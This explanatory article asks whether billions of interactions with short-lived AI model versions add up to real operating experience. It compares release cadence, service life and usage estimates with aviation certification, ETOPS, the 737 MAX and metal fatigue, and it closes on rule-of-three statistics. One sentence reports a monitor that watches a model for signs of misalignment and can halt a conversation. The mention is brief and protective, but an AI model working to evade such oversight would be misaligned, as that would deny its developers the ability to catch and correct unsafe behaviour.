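# AI release cadence and operating experience: do billions of interactions with short-lived models add up?

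## How long does an AI model version stay in service, and how much use does it get?

Operating experience is what people learn about a design by using it, both from failures and from use without failures. Engineers rely on it when testing before release cannot show how safe a system is. For most machines, it builds up slowly. An airliner type can stay in service for decades, and each year of flying adds evidence about the same design.

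A popular large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, answers hundreds of millions of messages a day. Its developer releases a replacement within weeks or months, and the replacement starts with no record of its own. Together, the industry's models get an enormous amount of use, but few single models are used heavily for as long as a year. It is debatable whether this amounts to deep experience with any one model.

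On one view, the fast pace of releases is an advantage. A developer that ships a new model every few weeks repeats the cycle of release, failure, diagnosis and repair many times a year, far more often than the maker of a physical product can. Heavy use may also reveal quite rare failures within a few weeks, so a short-lived model can still provide substantial operating experience. Successive models from the same developer use similar methods and data, and often the same underlying network, so lessons from one can be applied directly to the next.

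The opposite view holds that a record of good behaviour belongs to the particular model that produced it. Retraining changes weights throughout the network, and the developer cannot limit the effect to the fault it meant to fix, so some of the evidence about the old model no longer applies to the new one. Some failures also take calendar time to appear, however heavy the traffic. A model used mostly between September and November is not tested during a spring tax season, and people who look for ways to abuse a model need time to find and share them.

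Both sides can accept that the loop is fast and that each replacement loses something. They disagree about how many of the lessons from one model's use still apply to the next. If nearly all do, ten models with ten weeks of service each come close to one model with a hundred weeks, but if almost none do, each model has only its own ten weeks of experience.

### Versions, base models and products

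A language model is a large network of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. In the first and most expensive stage of training, the developer has the network repeatedly predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing and code, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet a dependable assistant.

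In post-training, the developer keeps adjusting the same weights, using examples of good answers, ratings of the model's replies by people or other models, and tasks whose results a program can check. This stage shapes the refusals, tone and approach to tasks that users notice. A developer can run post-training several times from the same base model, so one base model can lead to several finished models.

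A version is one fixed set of weights as its developer released it. Any change to the weights, however small, makes a new version. Under this strict rule, many models marketed as one count as separate versions.

Users rarely interact with a model version on its own. The developer puts it in a product that includes a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), filters that screen questions and answers, and tools such as web search. Changes to any of these can alter what users experience while the weights stay the same. OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of changes for software developers, has many examples of such changes from 2026. In June OpenAI let its web search return images as well as text. In September it added a monitor to GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, that looks for signs of misalignment while the model works and can stop a conversation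 for review. In October it changed how its agent service condenses long sessions.

Models with different names can share the same weights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos is open only to members of trusted access programs. A single name can also cover several sets of weights. OpenAI sells access to ChatGPT's current model under the name "chat-latest", and it put a new snapshot behind that name on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. Around 28 May, OpenAI also made GPT-5.5 Instant more accurate and less wordy without changing its name, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Announces GPT-5.5 System Updates and Plans to Retire Older AI Models* (2026). Users had no way to tell whether OpenAI had changed the model's weights or its instructions.

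The software that prepares a model's inputs can also cause failures. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into numbers for the network. The bug had made both models worse at understanding images. OpenAI did not mention new weights, but it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Image errors collected during those three days would have told an engineer little about either version's weights. To attribute a failure to a model's design, an engineer needs to know which weights and surrounding software were running at the time.

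Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. Airlines count it in flights or hours. For a chatbot, the obvious unit is the interaction, which is one user message and the model's reply. Service life is how long a version stays in use. A figure for service life is meaningful only if "in use" is defined, because it can mean that the version leads the field, is a product's default, or is still sold to developers.

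### How often new versions appear

Sullivan (2026), in a Fast Company article that the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat carried in Arabic, counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between January and late September 2026. Anthropic sped up from one release every 46 days in the first half of the year to one every 26 days in the second. OpenAI slowed slightly, from one every 46 days to one every 51. These counts depend on which models are considered flagships, and the term has no fixed meaning.

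The increase in release pace is steeper over a longer period. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the two companies together released a model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. The ten main Chinese developers also released at least 28 flagships in the first 265 days of 2026.

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted flagship releases from seven developers and found 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 in 2025. That gap is the time between releases by any of the seven companies, so it doesn't show how long a model lasts. Spread evenly over the seven, the 2025 releases come to one flagship per company about every 106 days, and those in early 2026 to one about every 55 days.

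Many releases are also less new than they look. Sullivan points out that once a developer has finished a major model, it can derive several cheaper or more specialised ones from it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna brought GPT-6 Astra's advances to everyday use at lower cost. Anthropic presented Claude Opus 5.5 as matching Claude Fable 5.1 on most tasks while costing about 40% less to run than Opus 5, its predecessor. The time between wholly new flagships barely changed at either company during 2026.

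This matters for both of the opening views. If most releases are close relatives of a model already in service, replacing a model discards less operating experience than the number of releases suggests. But a cheaper version still has its own weights, so it can fail in its own ways, and a company that sells five related models at once divides its users among them. Sullivan also quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, who says investors will want to know whether faster releases bring lasting revenue or merely shorten each model's life while computing and safety costs stay high.

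AI companies continued to release new models at short intervals in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Announcements* page dates Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, 69 days after Fable 5.1. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's model for the hardest projects. OpenAI updated the smaller Sol models more often. It released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, so GPT-6 Sol was the newest Sol for one week. Google has kept a similar pace with its cheaper Flash line. Learn Prompting's *New Models From Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI, and an AGI Claim* noted that Gemini 3.8 Flash, released on 2 September, was the third Flash model in six weeks.

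Following only the top model in one company's range gives a steadier figure. The site endoflife.date, which tracks when software products lose support, lists release dates for the stable models that OpenAI offers to developers. If we count GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as the line of succession, the seven gaps between releases range from 29 to 97 days, with a median of 75. Releases have not clearly sped up within that line, as the last three gaps were 77, 56 and 75 days.

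### Three measures of service life

The shortest measure of a model's life is its time in the lead. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor who writes about the AI market, puts the average frontier model's time at the top at 41 days. The exact number depends on the ranking and how ties are counted, but the history of GPT-6 Astra is roughly consistent with it. OpenAI released that model on 3 September. Before the company had a successor ready, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, and Claude Fable 5.2 had passed it on some coding benchmarks. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports these details and gives the index scores after the November releases as 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon. By then GPT-6.2 Sol, a much cheaper model, had matched GPT-6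 Astra.

Whether a model is the best available, though, is a poor guide to how much use it gets. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to models from many companies, 84% of the text goes through models that are not state of the art, according to another post by Tunguz (2026). Users mostly choose models that cost a small fraction of what the leaders do. A version that was never the best can therefore build up a very large record of use, and a high price may keep the best version's record modest.

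A version's time as a product's default matters more, since most people never change the setting. Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 5 the default for its Free and Pro plans on 30 June 2026 (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026) and announced Sonnet 5.5 about 90 days later. ChatGPT seems to change versions more often. If each new snapshot behind "chat-latest" was a new version, the earlier ones lasted 27, 43 and 62 days. The published model names changed less often than the snapshots.

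A model may stay in a product as an option after it has stopped being the default. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI withdrew both GPT-5 and GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 190 days and 21 months after their respective releases (OpenAI, 2026). It had first withdrawn GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but restored it after some paying users asked for more time. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, after 119 days, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI kept all three models available through its API, the interface other firms' software uses to send requests to a model.

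Availability to developers is the longest of the three lifespans. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, at least three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance reasons require faster retirement. The table uses release and shutdown dates from endoflife.date, and the day counts are the number of days between them.

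| Model | Released | API shutdown | Days available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 1,319 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 976 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 687 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 491 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 505 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | 23 July 2026 | 217 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 3 March 2026 | 10 August 2026 | 160 |
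| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | none announced by 26 November 2026 | 217 so far |

The time general-purpose models stay on sale has fallen from more than three and a half years to about sixteen months. The chat and coding variants of the GPT-5 series have shorter lives, from about five months for GPT-5.3 Chat to nearly fourteen for GPT-5.3-Codex. For some of the older models, the figures overstate how long a single version lasted, because each row covers a model name, which can include several versions. OpenAI lists two GPT-4o snapshots, from August and November 2024, for shutdown in January 2027, so the 976 days for GPT-4o cover more than one version.

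The measures can differ widely for a single model. GPT-5.1 was OpenAI's newest flagship for 29 days, was a choice in ChatGPT for 119, and will have been on sale to developers for 505 by the time it is retired. GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5 as the flagship after 77 days, but developers can still use GPT-5.5. OpenAI had not announced its retirement by late November 2026, so the notice period should keep it on sale until at least late May 2027, about thirteen months after release.

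Developers of closed models can also withdraw them at short notice, because every request runs on servers they control or rent. A government suspension took Claude Fable 5 out of service for 19 days in June 2026, and it returned on 1 July, according to the programming newsletter codingwithroby (2026). A closed version's service life has a definite end, and its developer can in principle see most of its use.

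Open-weight models have no fixed service life, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. People can customise these models and run them independently of the company's own service, according to an NDTV report on the sixteen models that Chinese companies launched in September 2026. The developer can stop hosting a version but cannot recall the copies, and the owner of a private copy doesn't have to report its failures to anyone. Customisation also changes the weights, so one published model can turn into thousands of versions, each with a small operating record. Open-weight models are a growing part of the market. At Vercel, a web-hosting company whose gateway routes developers' requests to many models, their share of traffic rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

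### How use is spread over a version's life

People use model versions less as they age, so long availability adds less exposure than it would if use stayed constant. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported from Vercel's data that models have a half-life of about six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. Tunguz similarly found that only between under 10% and about 40% of a model's users remain five months after adopting it, compared with roughly 90% for ordinary business software.

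A simple calculation gives an idea of the effect. Suppose a version's use starts at its peak and halves every 42 days. Its use over an unlimited life then equals 42 / ln 2, or about 61 days at the peak rate. The share that falls within the first 90 days is

1 − 2^(−90/42) ≈ 0.77.

So more than three quarters of the version's total use comes in its first three months, and the rest comes during the remaining year or more that it stays on the developers' price list. Real curves differ from this one, because use takes some time to build up and a few companies with slow approval procedures may stay on an old version until the last day. But 90 days is a fair estimate of the period in which a version gets most of its use, and it is close to the time Sonnet 5 had before its successor and to OpenAI's median of 75 days between flagships.

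### An estimate of interactions per version

No developer publishes how many interactions each of its versions has handled. The formula N = m × d × s gives the order of magnitude, where N is the number of interactions, m is the number of messages the product receives per day, d is the number of days the version serves, and s is the version's share of the traffic.

According to press reports in 2025, ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that rate, all the versions in ChatGPT together would receive about 225 billion prompts over 90 days.

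A version's share of traffic is the least certain of the three inputs. The most used model on Vercel's gateway in July 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, handled nearly a fifth of all tokens there, 70% more than the next model. Developers on such a gateway choose among many companies' models, whereas ChatGPT users can choose only among OpenAI's and usually keep the default. The default version could therefore handle half of ChatGPT's traffic or more. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both serve several versions at once, for different plans and kinds of question, which lowers each version's share.

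| Share of traffic | Steady use for 90 days | Use that halves every 42 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5 billion | 12 billion |
| 20% | 45 billion | 23 billion |
| 50% | 112.5 billion | 59 billion |

The last column applies the half-life from Vercel's data, taking the share in the first column as the first-day share. A steady fifth of the traffic gives 45 billion interactions, a reasonable working figure for one widely used version. That is 500 million a day, or nearly 5,800 a second.

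The estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two or three. The prompt count dates from 2025 and excludes API use of the same version, so the true total may well be higher. But the estimate also assumes a steady rate of use over 90 days, which could make it too high. If the ChatGPT default changes every 27 to 62 days, a version spends less time as the default than the estimate assumes. Smaller companies' models and specialised variants will get far less use than this.

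Interactions also vary in how much work they involve. A request for a recipe and an instruction to rebuild a company's accounting software each count as one interaction, but the second may take the model hours and include hundreds of steps at which it could go wrong. Many of the 45 billion messages also closely resemble one another, so that figure is only an upper limit on the number of different situations the version encountered.

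## How does aviation build up experience with one aircraft type?

An airliner's operating record starts with a type certificate, a regulator's finding that a design meets its safety standards. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these certificates. The manufacturer may build thousands of aircraft to the certified design, so a fault in one may exist in all of them, and every flight by any of them adds to the same record. An AI version resembles an aircraft type in this respect, since all its copies run the same weights.

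### From one fault to a fix for the whole fleet

After certification, the manufacturer must still report serious failures and defects to the FAA, and airlines have their own reporting duties. Investigators look for the cause, and the manufacturer designs a correction. If other aircraft of the type are likely to have the same fault, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or modify all of them. Airlines may not fly an aircraft that doesn't comply.

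The early history of the Boeing 777, a large twin-engine airliner that entered service in June 1995, has many small examples of reporting and repair. The FAA listed problems with the type's engines in the Federal Register (2003), the US government's journal of rules. On 11 October 1996, the crew of a 777 with Rolls-Royce engines diverted after losing oil about five hours into a flight. Mechanics found a cracked shroud around a drive shaft and, while investigating it, an unrelated fuel leak from a cracked weld. Two weeks later, the same kind of crack was found after another flight ended with low oil.

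Repairs can also introduce faults. In August 1996 a crew shut down a Pratt & Whitney engine in flight because of low oil pressure. During a fleet-wide upgrade, someone had installed an oil line with its plastic shipping cap still inside. The problem recurred six weeks later and led to a second shutdown.

After a few years in service, an aircraft type has new parts, software and maintenance procedures, so its record covers a series of slightly different configurations. Engineers still treat it as one record because most changes are small, documented and confined to a known part of the aircraft, such as an oil line.

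### Changed versions of an old design

A manufacturer that wants to sell a larger or more efficient version of an aircraft usually applies to amend the existing certificate instead of seeking a new one. Boeing did this in December 1999 for the 777-200LR and 777-300ER, which had more powerful engines than the models they derived from and wingspans almost 13 feet wider.

A type certificate cites the regulations that applied to the original design. For the new 777s, Boeing had to meet either those regulations or the ones in force when it applied for the change. Today the newest standards apply by default, but a manufacturer can keep the older ones if the change isn't significant, for areas of the aircraft that the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the newest ones would be impractical or add little to safety. Much of a new model's approval can therefore rest on work from decades earlier.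 If existing standards don't cover a new feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

Regulators also scale testing to the size of the change. When engine makers produced higher-thrust versions of the original 777 engines, the FAA accepted the long tests of the earlier engines because the hardware was similar. It asked only for shorter tests of what had changed.

The Boeing 737 is the most extensive example. It entered service in 1968, and all its versions share one type certificate. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists the number of hull losses (aircraft destroyed or too badly damaged to be worth repairing) for each group of 737s, and the rate per million departures. Dividing the number of losses by the rate gives the approximate number of departures in millions.

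| 737 group | Hull losses to 2025 | Hull losses per million departures | Implied departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 103 | 1.76 | 59 million |
| 737-300 to -500 (Classic) | 68 | 0.88 | 77 million |
| 737-600 to -900 (Next Generation) | 23 | 0.16 | 144 million |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 | 7 million |

The family has made nearly 290 million departures, more than a quarter of the 998 million that Boeing counts for the worldwide jet fleet since 1959. Its hull-loss rate fell by a factor of eleven from the first group to the third. Some of that improvement came from better aircraft, but the later ones also flew when aviation as a whole was safer.

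### Accident rates by generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations by their technology. Each rate below is the most recent ten-year average that Airbus plots for that generation. For generations 3 and 4, the averages run to 2025.

| Generation | First in service | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
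|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early jets with dials and gauges | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1964 | More capable autopilots | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, better navigation, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire: computers carry out the pilot's commands and keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Generation 4 aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, according to Airbus' *Accident Rates*. The 737 family alone has made about as many.

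The averages leave out the years that matter most for a comparison with short-lived AI versions. Airbus starts each series in the generation's tenth year of service, so the line for generation 4 begins in 1997. Four A320s, the first aircraft type of that generation, had fatal crashes between June 1988 and September 1993, when the fleet was still small. Boeing's yearly figures show a similar pattern for jet travel as a whole, with fatal accident rates falling steeply during its first decade. High early rates may partly reflect chance, because a single crash has a large effect on the rate of a small fleet. But crews were also learning to use unfamiliar controls, and manufacturers had not yet found some of the faults.

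The figures can't separate the effect of better design from everything else that improved. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. *An 'aerial version of Moore's Law' has dramatically improved safety* (Ma, 2025) describes a study in which Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that the worldwide risk of death per boarding had halved about every ten years, from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. A newer type benefits from this trend whatever its design. It flies with better air traffic control and better-trained crews, and its designers have learned from the accidents of older types.

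Comparing generations 3 and 4 over the same ten years removes much of the trend, but generation 3's fatal accident rate is still about three times generation 4's. However, the two generations are used for different work. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft. Two were freighters more than 30 years old. The third was a regional jet that collided with an army helicopter, an accident that fly-by-wire controls would probably not have prevented.

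The comparison also depends on how Airbus groups the aircraft. Its own aircraft made 79% of generation 4's flights in 2025, and it places every 737 since the Classic in generation 3. Yet in Boeing's figures, the 737 Next Generation and the original A320 family have almost the same lifetime hull-loss rate, at 0.16 and 0.17 per million departures. Much of generation 3's higher average seems to come from other types.

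### Concorde and small numbers

A single accident can greatly change the accident rate of an aircraft type that flies little. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, carried passengers from 1976 without a fatal accident until 25 July 2000, when one crashed shortly after take-off from Paris, killing 113 people. A press report preserved in *Aircraft Safety Statistics* cites Boeing's calculation that the type's hull-loss rate had risen from zero to 11.64 per million flights, by far the worst of any jetliner then flying. AirSafe Journal put the rate of fatal events at 12.5 per million flights, but questioned whether this was a fair measure of the risk.

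The rates were so high because the whole fleet had made fewer than 100,000 flights in 24 years, as *The Concorde's Uncertain Future* noted. Boeing's figure implies about 86,000. One crash in 86,000 flights is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 65 per million. Other modern jets had roughly 1.5 fatal accidents per million flights at the time, which is well within that range. Concorde had made too few flights for either its perfect record before the crash or its high accident rate afterward to show whether it was more dangerous than an ordinary airliner.

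The Australian news site Crikey suggested that wider use of accident rates and their ten-year averages would end such anomalies. For Concorde, a ten-year average would have produced an even higher rate, because the one crash would have been divided by fewer flights than over 24 years.

Smaller incidents were a better guide to Concorde's safety than its crash record. The Concorde accident began when a tyre ran over a strip of metal on the runway and burst. Debris hit the wing, and a fuel tank ruptured. Concorde tyres had burst dozens of times before, and in a few cases the debris had punctured a tank.

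### How much experience is enough to cross an ocean?

For twin-engine flights far from an airport, regulators have put explicit numbers on the experience a design needs. If one engine fails, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the other. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the resulting distance limits back to 1936. From 1953, aircraft with two or three engines had to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport. The FAA exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964. In 1985 it began to allow twins with a good enough record to fly up to 120 minutes away, and in 1988 up to 180. The rules for these flights are called ETOPS, short for extended operations.

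The main measure is in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. An engine-hour is one engine running for one hour, so an eight-hour flight by a twin-engine aircraft adds 16. Under the standard method in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the world fleet of an aircraft with a particular engine must first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours. Its average shutdown rate over the latest 12 months must then be low enough for the distance from an airport that the manufacturer wants approved.

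| Maximum time from an airport | Permitted shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 |

The strictest rate equals about one shutdown in 6,200 eight-hour flights, as Defense Daily calculated. The danger comes from losing the second engine before landing. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, the chance of one shutdown on an eight-hour flight followed by another during a three-hour diversion is roughly

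(16 × 0.00002) × (3 × 0.00002) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸,

or one in about 50 million flights. This holds only if the two failures are independent. If a mechanic makes the same mistake on both engines, the real risk is much higher, and for this reason the ETOPS rules cover maintenance as well as engine design.

Airlines also need their own experience. The basic route to 120-minute approval requires an airline to operate the same combination of aircraft and engine for 12 consecutive months. The airline then needs another 12 months of 120-minute flights before it can move up to 180 minutes. Because these requirements are measured in months, an airline can't meet them faster by flying more.

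Monitoring continues after approval. Manufacturers must issue service information to keep the fleet's shutdown rate within the limit, according to the regulation as reproduced by the repair-station association ARSA (2024). For twin-engine aircraft, they must also track and report problems during the first 250,000 engine-hours, and continue until the shutdown rate is low enough and the FAA considers it stable, according to the rule as posted on CustomsMobile.

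The FAA may reduce the 250,000 hours if there are compensating factors, including experience with another aircraft, but the new aircraft itself must supply a significant part of the total.

### How the Boeing 777 did without a service record

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly the 777 across oceans from its first day in service, when it would have no record at all. In 1994 the FAA agreed to special conditions with five elements that together would substitute for experience:

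- a design that aimed to remove the causes of engine shutdowns
- lessons from the problems of earlier aircraft
- additional tests
- a standard for the number and kind of failures during flight testing
- a system for finding and correcting problems, both before and after entry into service

For each type of engine, one engine had to complete 3,000 simulated flights on a test stand, and a 777 had to make 1,000 actual flights. On 30 May 1995, the FAA approved the Pratt & Whitney version of the 777 for flights up to 180 minutes from an airport, before it had carried a paying passenger.

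The results were mostly good. None of the three engine types had a shutdown during its first year of service. After that, the highest 12-month shutdown rates were 0.018 per 1,000 hours for Pratt & Whitney and 0.016 for Rolls-Royce. General Electric's rate reached 0.021 for one month, slightly above the 0.02 limit. But significant design problems appeared in all three types after approval. Some were kept from causing a shutdown only by favourable circumstances or by mechanics who noticed them during unrelated work.

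The FAA reviewed the test reports and concluded that more thorough inspections could have revealed most of the early failures. Inspectors had recorded unusual conditions in parts after the 3,000-cycle tests, but they classed them as minor deviations and did not investigate how they might develop. Some of the same conditions later caused shutdowns or diversions. In 2003 the FAA made it compulsory to take the test engine apart completely and analyse anything abnormal.

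The FAA also dropped the requirement for 1,000 flights. Most shutdowns happen during take-off and climb, so the original plan called for many short flights, and only 91 of the 1,000 lasted two hours or more. Short flights rarely reveal some of the faults that matter over an ocean, such as trapped water freezing inside a component. The test therefore had the wrong operational profile, the mix of conditions a system meets in use, for its purpose. The FAA also acknowledged that such a test could not provide nearly enough data to measure reliability with confidence. The revised programme used longer flights in varied conditions to show that the aircraft could do the job, without claiming to measure its failure rate.

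The FAA thought design and testing made the aircraft reliable enough to begin service, though it did not claim they were equal to years of service. It expected problem tracking to deal with the faults they had missed. Similar reasoning now applies to airlines. By 2008 most new airline approvals for ETOPS relied on demonstrated procedures instead of a long record with the particular aircraft and engine.

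### Two derivatives with a good family record

Boeing tried a reduced version of this approach with the 737 Next Generation. The FAA had agreed to consider the aircraft for 120-minute flights after only 15,000 engine-hours of service, partly because the 737 Classic, from which it derived, had been exceptionally reliable. The new aircraft also did well in testing and reached 15,000 engine-hours in April 1998 without a shutdown. The lack of shutdowns was weak evidence, because even a fleet with the highest permitted shutdown rate would average only 0.75 shutdowns in 15,000 engine-hours.

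The first shutdown came on 9 May 1998, after about 30,000 hours. Five more followed by the end of July, and the rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 hours, above the limit of 0.05. The six shutdowns had three root causes. Airlines were adding hours so quickly that new problems appeared before Boeing and the engine maker could correct the known ones. Once the shutdowns stopped, the rapid growth in hours brought the rate down to within the limit by the end of the year. The FAA approved the aircraft about a year after it entered service, when the fleet had more than 300,000 engine-hours.

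The FAA concluded that above a certain rate of use, managing problems as they appear may become too expensive, and a manufacturer may do better to wait for ordinary service experience. Its current rules still include a route to approval that requires 15,000 engine-hours, but the manufacturer must also meet nearly all the requirements that apply to approval without a service record.

The next 737, the MAX, entered service in 2017 with a much more serious problem. Its engines are larger and sit further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which could move the tail surfaces to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and the pilots' manuals did not describe it.

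On 29 October 2018, a MAX operated by Lion Air went out of control while climbing from Jakarta and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. A faulty sensor reading had repeatedly activated MCAS. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that gave pilots a procedure to follow but left the software unchanged. In March 2019, a second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the type worldwide. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act.

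Earlier 737s had been flying for half a century, but none of those flights had used MCAS. Their record remained good evidence about the parts the MAX inherited, but it provided no evidence about MCAS or how pilots would respond when it failed. Boeing lists no MAX hull losses apart from these two in more than 7 million departures to the end of 2025, most of them flown by the corrected version.

### Metal fatigue

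Some failures appear only as an individual aircraft ages, so a large fleet of young aircraft won't reveal them. On every flight, cabin pressure stretches the fuselage slightly. After thousands of flights, tiny cracks can grow and join until the metal breaks.

The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Two broke up in the air in early 1954, after only about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. Investigators put the fuselage of another Comet in a tank of water and varied the pressure to imitate repeated flights. It failed after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Before the aircraft entered service, the manufacturer had tested a section of fuselage that lasted more than 15,000 pressure cycles. However, engineers had first subjected that section to much higher pressure than normal, which made the metal around its openings more resistant to fatigue. The result was misleading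 because the section was no longer like the aircraft in service.

The problem on Aloha Airlines Flight 243 took far longer to develop. On 28 April 1988, a 19-year-old Boeing 737-200 lost a large part of its cabin roof between two Hawaiian islands, and a flight attendant died. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights in about 35,500 hours, an average of 24 minutes each. Because the flights were so short, its hours understated its wear, and salty air had added corrosion. The 737 was by then one of the most widely used airliners, but few had made as many flights as this one. A 1987 airworthiness directive had required inspections of some of the joints involved, but it did not prevent the failure. The accident led regulators and manufacturers to set up programmes for ageing aircraft.

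Ten aircraft with 9,000 flights each have as many flights in total as the Aloha 737, but they would have shown little about the condition of its joints. Engineers can address this by aging one example faster than the rest. For the 777, the FAA required a test engine to stay ahead of the busiest engines in service, measured in cycles, during the first 250,000 engine-hours. Boeing's data indicated that 95% of new significant failure modes appeared on engines with no more than 3,000 cycles, so engineers could expect to find most problems this way.

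### How well does the comparison fit AI?

AI models are used far more often than aircraft. At the working figure of 500 million interactions a day, a widely used version takes two days to pass the jet fleet's 998 million departures. But the ETOPS rules also require calendar time, and most AI versions would not be in service long enough. A 12-month average makes little sense for GPT-6 Astra, which had a successor after 75 days. The 737 Next Generation is perhaps the closest parallel, because heavy use exposed its faults quickly but left its makers little time to correct them.

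Aviation's rates also depend on failures that people can recognise and count. An engine shutdown is obvious to the crew, and airlines and manufacturers must by law report it. Even so, accident figures can lag behind events. Airbus and Boeing had both left the June 2025 crash of a 787, which killed 260 people, out of their figures because investigators had not yet classified its cause. Failures are much harder to count with AI. A user may never notice that a convincing answer is false, or may notice and just ask again. AI has no generally accepted equivalent of the engine shutdown, so a developer can know how many interactions took place without knowing how many went wrong.

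AI versions have one advantage over aircraft, because their fixed weights don't wear out with use. A developer can therefore pool the use of all copies without worrying that some are more worn than others. A version can still become less reliable with age, but only because its information goes out of date, the software around it changes, or people find new ways to misuse it.

To fix a closed model, its developer can replace every copy at once, with no need to bring a fleet into the hangar, but it can't confine retraining to one part, as a mechanic can when fitting a new oil line. A 777 also does the same work it did in 1995, carrying people and cargo between airports, so flights from different decades are reasonably comparable. But new AI versions often take on tasks that their predecessors could not do, such as hours of unsupervised programming. The older versions' records offer little evidence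 about those tasks, just as the records of earlier 737s offered little about MCAS, which those planes didn't have.

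## What can failure-free use of one version prove?

A version that handles billions of interactions without a particular failure may still be capable of it. Statisticians can calculate an upper bound on the probability of that failure. The simplest calculation assumes that every interaction is an independent trial and that the operational profile never changes. Messages to one model resemble one another too much to be fully independent, so the results below are the most favourable case.

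### The rule of three

Suppose a failure has probability p in each interaction. The chance of avoiding it once is 1 − p, and the chance of avoiding it n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record with no failures would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

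p ≈ 3 / n.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, took it from a 1983 paper by Hanley and recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no complications. Eypasch looked at published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

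The bound is the highest probability reasonably compatible with the record, and the true probability may be far lower. It applies to one defined kind of failure at a time. A popular AI model makes some mistake every minute, but it may never, for example, recommend a lethal dose of a medicine while in service. If the failure happens once, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and if twice, to about 6.3.

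### Comparing a version with an aircraft type

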